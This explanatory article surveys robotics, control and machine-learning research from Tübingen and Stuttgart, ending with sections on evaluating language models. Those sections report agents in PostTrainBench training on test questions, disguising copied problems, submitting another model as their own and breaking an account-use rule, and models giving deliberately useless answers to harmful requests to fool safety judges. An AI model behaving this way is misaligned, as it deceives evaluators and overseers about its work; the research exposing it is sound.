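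Software that recovers bodies from video could also help track people. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems offers the SMPL download only for noncommercial research. The Max Planck Society explicitly prohibits military and surveillance use of BEDLAM and of SMPL-X, the version of SMPL with movable hands and a face. But its *SMPL-BODY Creative Commons License* lets anyone use finished SMPL bodies, without the shape offsets, for any purpose if they give credit. The bans also do not apply to developers who use a rival model such as MHR.

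### A fingertip with a camera inside

Body models are also starting to provide training material for robots. FAB can transfer a person's movements to a humanoid robot, and in a simulation the robot followed a person up reconstructed stairs. But video does not record how hard a hand presses, and a robot that handles objects needs to sense that pressure directly.

Katherine Kuchenbecker's and Georg Martius's groups built a touch sensor called Insight, which Sun, Kuchenbecker and Martius (2022) described in *A soft thumb-sized vision-based sensor with accurate all-round force perception*. Insight is a hollow, cone-shaped fingertip with a soft rubber skin over a stiff frame. A camera inside films the back of the skin under coloured lights. When something presses on the fingertip, the skin bends and the pattern of light and colour in the image changes.

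A neural network converts this image into a force map, which gives the strength and direction of the force at many points on the surface. To train it, the team had a machine press probes against the fingertip and record the camera image, the position and the total force. No instrument could measure how the force spread across the skin, so the team took those labels from a computer simulation of the rubber.

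For forces between 0.03 and 2 N, Insight located contacts to within about 0.4 mm, with errors of about 0.03 N in the force's strength, roughly the weight of three grams, and about 5 degrees in its direction. The sensor measures sideways forces as well as direct pressure, which helps a robot detect when an object starts to slip. The network was trained on one kind of skin under controlled contacts, so a worn or replaced skin could change the images and make its estimates less accurate.

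Andrussow, Sun and colleagues then made a smaller version, the size of a human fingertip, which they presented in *Minsight* (2023). It produces 60 force maps a second. Its errors were somewhat larger, at 0.6 mm in position and 0.07 N in force. The team also tested it on a robot. Using touch alone, the robot followed a moving human finger, and it detected hard lumps inside soft rubber with 98% accuracy.

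### Safety through soft hardware

Touch lets a robot react to contact, but a robot that learns by trial and error will make many bad movements before it makes good ones. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. At the speed of table tennis, a bad action can break a stiff arm. Engineers could restrict the arm to slow movements, but then it could not learn to smash the ball.

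Büchler, Guist and colleagues (2022) avoided this restriction in *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots*. Opposing pairs of air-filled artificial muscles move the joints of their robot arm. These soft muscles give way under load, so the arm could withstand random, fast commands. The learning algorithm needed no safety rules, and its reward even encouraged fast shots.

The robot trained with its real arm and simulated balls. The team replayed previously recorded ball paths in a simulation while the arm swung, and the computer calculated where each ball would have gone after hitting the racket. The team therefore did not have to collect balls over thousands of attempts, while the muscles, which were the hardest part to simulate, remained real. The trained robot could return real balls at an average of 5 m/s and smash them at 12 m/s.

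The experiment showed that the arm could learn without destroying itself, but not that a person could safely stand in its way. Guist and colleagues studied collisions in *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (2024), which presented a new arm with muscles at its base and tendons running to the joints. This design makes the moving part lighter, and the arm hit obstacles with much lower peak forces than robots with motors near their joints.

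D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a higher level of play by training a conventional arm largely in simulation, where mistakes do no damage. According to their *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), the robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners but none of the most advanced players. Soft hardware is therefore not necessary for learning the game, but it allows a robot to learn on the real machine.

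### Safety through proof

Control engineers at the University of Stuttgart have worked on mathematical guarantees for controllers. They start from model predictive control, a standard method in industry. At every step, the controller plans the inputs that best bring the system to its target while respecting limits, such as a maximum pressure. It then applies the start of the plan, measures the result and plans again. Normally this requires a model of the system. *Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees* (Berberich, Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2021) replaces the model with one recording of the system's past behaviour.

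This works because valid behaviours of a linear system add up to other valid behaviours. Suppose a water level follows the rule y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + u(t), where u is the inflow, and the controller does not know the rule. It has only a recording with the inflows 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and the levels 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 1.125. The first two steps of the recording are:

- At level 0, an inflow of 1 led to level 1.
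- At level 1, an inflow of 0 led to level 0.5.

To predict the next level when the current level is 2 and the inflow is 3, the controller adds three times the first step to twice the second. This gives 3·1 + 2·0.5 = 4, the same answer as the unknown rule. A 2005 theorem by Willems and colleagues extends this method to longer sequences and larger systems, as long as the recorded inputs vary enough.

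Berberich and colleagues assume that:

- the system is linear, does not change over time and responds fully to its inputs
- the engineer knows an upper limit on the number of its internal variables
- the recorded inputs vary enough
- the measurements are exact
- the controller can find a valid plan at the start.

They then prove that the controller will always find another valid plan, and that the system will stay within its limits and approach the target exponentially fast.

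Real measurements contain noise, so the team also proved a weaker result. If the noise is small enough, a modified controller brings the system close to the target, and how close depends on the noise. This version guarantees that the inputs stay within their limits but not that the measured outputs do, and safety limits, such as a maximum water level, often apply to outputs. *Robust Constraint Satisfaction in Data-Driven MPC* (2020) added a guarantee for the outputs by having the controller plan with a safety margin that covers the possible error.

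Many real systems are not linear. In *Data-driven model predictive control* (2021), the same four researchers controlled a real, nonlinear system of four connected water tanks by constantly replacing old data with new measurements. Such a system is almost linear near its current state. That approximation is good for water levels, which change slowly, but much less accurate for a fast-moving arm.

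Büchler's robot would violate several of the theorem's assumptions, because its air muscles respond nonlinearly and their behaviour depends on their previous movements and changes as they warm up. The proof therefore does not apply to the table tennis arm, although the arm's softness protects it even when nobody can model it. In a chemical plant, a proven limit can prevent an excessive temperature, which soft materials cannot do. A robot that works near people would probably need both guarantees for the parts that engineers understand well and soft hardware for the rest.

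### World models

The latest projects from these laboratories aim to build robots that can predict the consequences of their actions in many situations. A world model is a learned system that predicts what happens next from the current state of a scene and a possible action. The prediction can be a video frame or a compact description, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. A robot can use the model to compare several plans before it moves, or train inside it as it would in a simulator.

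Small errors can grow quickly when a model bases each prediction on the last. If each step increases the error by 5%, an error of 1 cm grows to about 11 cm after 50 steps. A model trained only on video can also treat a correlation as a cause. Cars with their wipers on take longer to stop because the road is wet, but the model might wrongly predict that a car would stop sooner if the driver switched the wipers off.

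Two organisations in Tübingen took up this work in 2026. One is KE:SAI, a non-profit laboratory that the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Paris laboratory Kyutai launched in May. Andreas Geiger, a professor at the University of Tübingen, runs it, and Bernhard Schölkopf is a co-founder. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* (2026), the laboratory will develop compact representations of the world so that robots can learn in simulation with less data and computing power. Its first goal is a complete set of self-driving software that anyone can use and change.

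The founders of the start-up Ontic Labs include Wieland Brendel, Georg Martius and Gerard Pons-Moll, one of SMPL's creators. The company wants to learn physics from large amounts of video and make that knowledge available to any robot. In July, ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) announced that Germany's innovation agency SPRIND had chosen Ontic Labs as one of ten teams in a European competition, with up to €3 million for the first stage.

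Neither announcement included a test result. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen credits Kashyap Chitta, another founder of KE:SAI, with methods that won awards in several autonomous driving competitions. Those awards are evidence that the founders are skilled at building driving systems, but not that a world model learned from video can predict the effects of a robot's actions in unfamiliar places. A convincing test would compare the model's predictions with what happens when a real robot carries out actions absent from the training data.

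## Robustness, interpretability, fairness and the testing of language models

Faults in an image classifier or a language model can stay hidden much longer than those in a robot, which will soon drop something if it wrongly predicts the effects of its actions. This is because a classifier or language model may score well on a test by relying on clues that fail outside it. Groups in Tübingen have designed experiments to expose such faults, first in image-recognition networks and more recently in language models.

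### Texture and shape

Many researchers assumed that neural networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, including Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel, tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard type for images. They made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, classified the same images.

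| | Share of decisions that followed the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

These figures exclude answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Such answers were common because many of the images were hard to recognise.

Texture is often enough to do well on ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. On these images the patch network's score fell to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them followed shape in 81% of its decisions, compared with 22% when trained on the original photographs. It also handled noise and changes in contrast better, though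 neither was part of its training, but it did not handle blur better.

Training only on the repainted images lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and finishing with ordinary ones brought accuracy back to 76.7%. The experiment does not prove that attention to shape made the network more robust, because the repainted images were also more varied than the originals.

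All four networks date from 2015 or earlier. Much larger networks rely far more on shape. Google's ViT-22B, from 2023, followed shape in 87% of its decisions on such images. Work on convolutional networks continues, for instance in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

### Adversarial examples

Anyone can see that a cat with elephant skin is odd. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, and the change may be too small to notice. If a classifier g assigns an image x to its correct class c, an adversarial example is an image z with

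g(z) ≠ c and d(x, z) ≤ ε.

Here d measures the distance between the two images and ε is the largest distance allowed. Often d is the largest change to any single pixel value.

Small changes to a picture can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and answers "cow" if the sum is positive. An attacker who changes every number by 8/255, or about 0.03, in whichever direction lowers the sum can reduce it by about 0.96. If a picture of a cow originally scored 0.9, the classifier no longer answers "cow", although the picture looks almost the same.

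The usual method of attacking neural networks, projected gradient descent, calculates which pixel changes would most increase the network's error, makes a small change in that direction, undoes whatever exceeds the limit on the total change, and repeats the process. Developers used this attack to test their own defences, but an attack can fail either because the defence is good or because the attack is weak.

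Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of the failures to the usual measure of error, which depends on the probabilities that the network gives each class. If the correct class leads by 2 in the network's raw scores, multiplying all scores by 100 changes no decision, but it raises the lead to 200 and lowers the probability of a wrong class to about e⁻²⁰⁰. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction in which to change the image. Croce and Hein added a measure that uses ratios of score differences. For an image with scores of 5, 3 and 1, where 5 belongs to the correct class, it equals −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 when the scores are multiplied by 100. They also made the attack shorten its steps when progress stalls.

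Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- the improved step-by-step attack with the usual measure of error
- the same attack with the new measure
- a search for the smallest change that alters the decision
- a random search that needs only the network's scores.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. One defence shows why a single attack isn't enough. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. The search for the smallest change never succeeded, leaving accuracy at 79.3%, but the random search cut it to 20.4%, and all four attacks together cut it to 18.5%.

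Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models whose answers involve no randomness. Accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. One model's accuracy dropped from 64% to zero. Accuracy was also lower than reported in all nine tests of defences that add randomness.

The best surviving defences used adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it the right answers for the altered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the best model got 89.7% of unaltered pictures right and 59.5% under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. The 59.5% figure may be too high, since a stronger attack could succeed where AutoAttack failed, so Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. Some networks have mathematical guarantees, as the Stuttgart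 controllers do, but for large changes to CIFAR-10 pictures these guarantees were still weaker than the robustness that adversarial training achieved in tests.

By 2022, a public leaderboard used AutoAttack to rank more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The best models have since passed 70% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, still well below their accuracy on unaltered pictures.

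### What single units respond to

Developers might catch a network's reliance on texture or grass earlier if they could see what its parts respond to. Some researchers hoped this would get easier as networks grew, because a larger network could devote a separate unit to each feature. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea on 767 units from nine networks.

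For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then predicted which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which has 6.8 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest of the nine has 89 million, and two had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The team also tried synthetic images, computed to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Adversarial training made these images more useful, but they helped less than photographs for every network.

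The 80% also came from the easiest version of the task, in which one of the two new images was among the most activating in all of ImageNet and the other was among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic examples. People could recognise the extreme cases without understanding how a unit usually behaves.

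The study examined units one at a time, but a network may spread a feature over many units. Researchers have since focused much of their effort on finding these combinations of units, with tools such as sparse autoencoders. Large networks may therefore be easier to understand than the study suggests, but its results give no reason to expect that size alone will make them easier to understand.

### Explanations in a dispute

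A bank customer who is refused a loan needs to know the reason for the refusal, not understand every unit in the model. Many programs compute such a reason after the decision. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that these explanations cannot settle a dispute when the company providing them and the person receiving them have opposing interests.

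Suppose a bank takes an applicant's income in thousands of euros, subtracts 10 for anyone from a poor neighbourhood and approves scores of 40 or more. An applicant from such a neighbourhood earns 45,000 euros, scores 35 and is refused. Two explanations are equally correct:

- With an income of 50,000 euros, the applicant would have got the loan.
- With the same income and an address elsewhere, the applicant would have got the loan.

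The bank will prefer the first explanation. The applicant cannot refute it, because it is true, and may never learn about the second. Bordt and colleagues point out that there is no single correct explanation to compare it with. A real model with hundreds of inputs allows far more explanations, and a company can pick the one that suits it without tampering with the explanation software.

This criticism applies less to an engineer debugging a model, who has no reason to pick a flattering explanation. In a dispute, it is more useful to let an examiner run the model on inputs they choose. In the example, changing only the address would immediately reveal the penalty.

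### A causal definition of discrimination

Statistics alone often cannot show whether that penalty is discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two departments. Engineering admits 60% of its applicants and history 20%, whatever their gender. If 80 of the men but only 20 of the women choose engineering, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. These totals suggest discrimination, even though men and women are admitted at the same rate within each department.

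*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus and colleagues, 2017) proposed using the graph of a structural causal model to judge whether a decision is discriminatory. In the example of admissions, one path runs from gender through the choice of department to admission, and an arrow may also run directly from gender to admission. Users of the method label a variable "resolving" if they consider gender's influence through it acceptable. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path from gender reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. Only the direct arrow counts as discrimination if the choice of department is resolving; otherwise, the path through the department counts too.

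A second criterion concerns proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected attribute, such as a name that indicates gender or an address that indicates ethnicity. It requires that an intervention on the proxy leave the distribution of decisions unchanged:

P(decision | do(proxy = a)) = P(decision | do(proxy = b)) for all values a and b.

Deleting the proxy from the data may not achieve this. Suppose living in a poor neighbourhood lowers test scores by 10 points, because fewer families there can pay for tutoring, and the university admits by test score alone. Its formula never uses the address, but an intervention that moved an applicant to a poor neighbourhood would still lower the chance of admission. Adding 10 points for applicants from these neighbourhoods removes the effect, but the university needs the address to do this. Kilbertus and colleagues developed an algorithm for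 removing one kind of discrimination when the relationships are linear, as they are in this example.

The main objection is that people can disagree about the graph, and some of these disagreements are about values. For example, people may disagree about whether the choice of department is still an acceptable reason for unequal admissions if schools have steered girls away from engineering. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, a later account of the proposal, openly treats such labels as "deliberate judgment calls".

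Other disagreements are about facts that the data may not contain. Women who apply to engineering might be better qualified than the men on average, and the admissions committee might mark them down. Both groups could then have the same 60% admission rate despite the discrimination. If the university has no record of qualifications, its figures are consistent with a causal graph with or without a direct arrow from gender to admission. An experiment could help, such as sending the committee identical applications under male and female names. Without such evidence, the causal definition makes the disagreement explicit but does not resolve it.

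### Agents that train other models

Language models, too, can score high on a test for the wrong reason, which is why Leeb and colleagues wanted benchmark designers to state their causal assumptions. Scores are harder to interpret for language model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a terminal or a browser, because they can act on the test itself. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), including Bethge and Maksym Andriushchenko, encountered this problem in *PostTrainBench*, which measured whether agents can do AI research.

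The agents had to do post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small base model, a target test, internet access and 10 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia processor, but no training data or starter code. There were 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models with seven tests, on subjects from mathematics to health advice. Agents were not allowed to train on the test questions, change the scoring software or substitute another model. A separate language model looked for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the base model's original score.

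| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Official post-trained versions | 51.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Trained by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% |
| Trained by GPT-5.2 | 21.4% |
| Base models with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Base models without examples | 7.5% |

The best agent tripled the score of the plain base models, but a better prompt could achieve most of this gain. Base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, and a little training corrects that. Agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which must also serve many other purposes.

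Agents improved quickly on *PostTrainBench*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, while the best agent in the ICML 2026 version of the paper scored 27.9%. Stronger models have appeared since then, so these scores do not show what agents can do now.

Some agents engaged in reward hacking, raising their measured scores in ways that defeated the purpose of the task. An audit of the later runs flagged 23 cases of training on test material across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 trained on a complete science test, repeated ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and in one case renamed their functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model as its own work after several failed attempts at training.

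In another case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was allowed to use a paid OpenAI account only for scoring. After two and a half hours it noted that it was not allowed to use the account to generate training data, but at about hour seven it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text that the agent could process. Repeating the rule might prevent this kind of violation, but it would do little to stop an agent from disguising copied problems.

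Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also received 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general trend is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags. The model that checked for violations can also miss cases or raise false alarms. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute also reports cheating in all of its own capability evaluations.

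### Useless answers to harmful requests

Safety tests can also mislead when a model only appears to comply. A typical test sends a model harmful requests and counts how often it complies, usually with a second model as the judge. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models, instead of refusing, give answers that sound harmful but contain subtle errors that make them useless. The team, which included Bethge, Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, calls this strategic dishonesty.

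Useless answers can distort a model's safety score. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 40, but 30 of those answers are deliberately useless. A judge that cannot spot the errors would report a harmful response rate of 40%, although only 10% of the responses could help anyone do harm. A second model that refuses 75 requests and answers 25 correctly would look safer, even though it gives useful help more than twice as often.

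The behaviour varies unpredictably, even between models of the same family. Panfilov and colleagues found no clear cause, but more capable models were better at it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a correction designed for one model will work on another.

False answers are a poor substitute for refusals, though they may frustrate criminals, because a model that mistakes a chemist's legitimate question for a harmful one could give the chemist a wrong answer with no warning. Expert judges could check whether the instructions would work, but they would cost more. Panfilov and colleagues also found that probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can detect the dishonesty. A probe can combine many units, so it can be useful even if nobody understands what each one does.

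Members of the Cyber Valley laboratories also have advisory roles in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which reviews the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, and in the scientific panel that supports enforcement of the EU AI Act. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI draws on their expertise.
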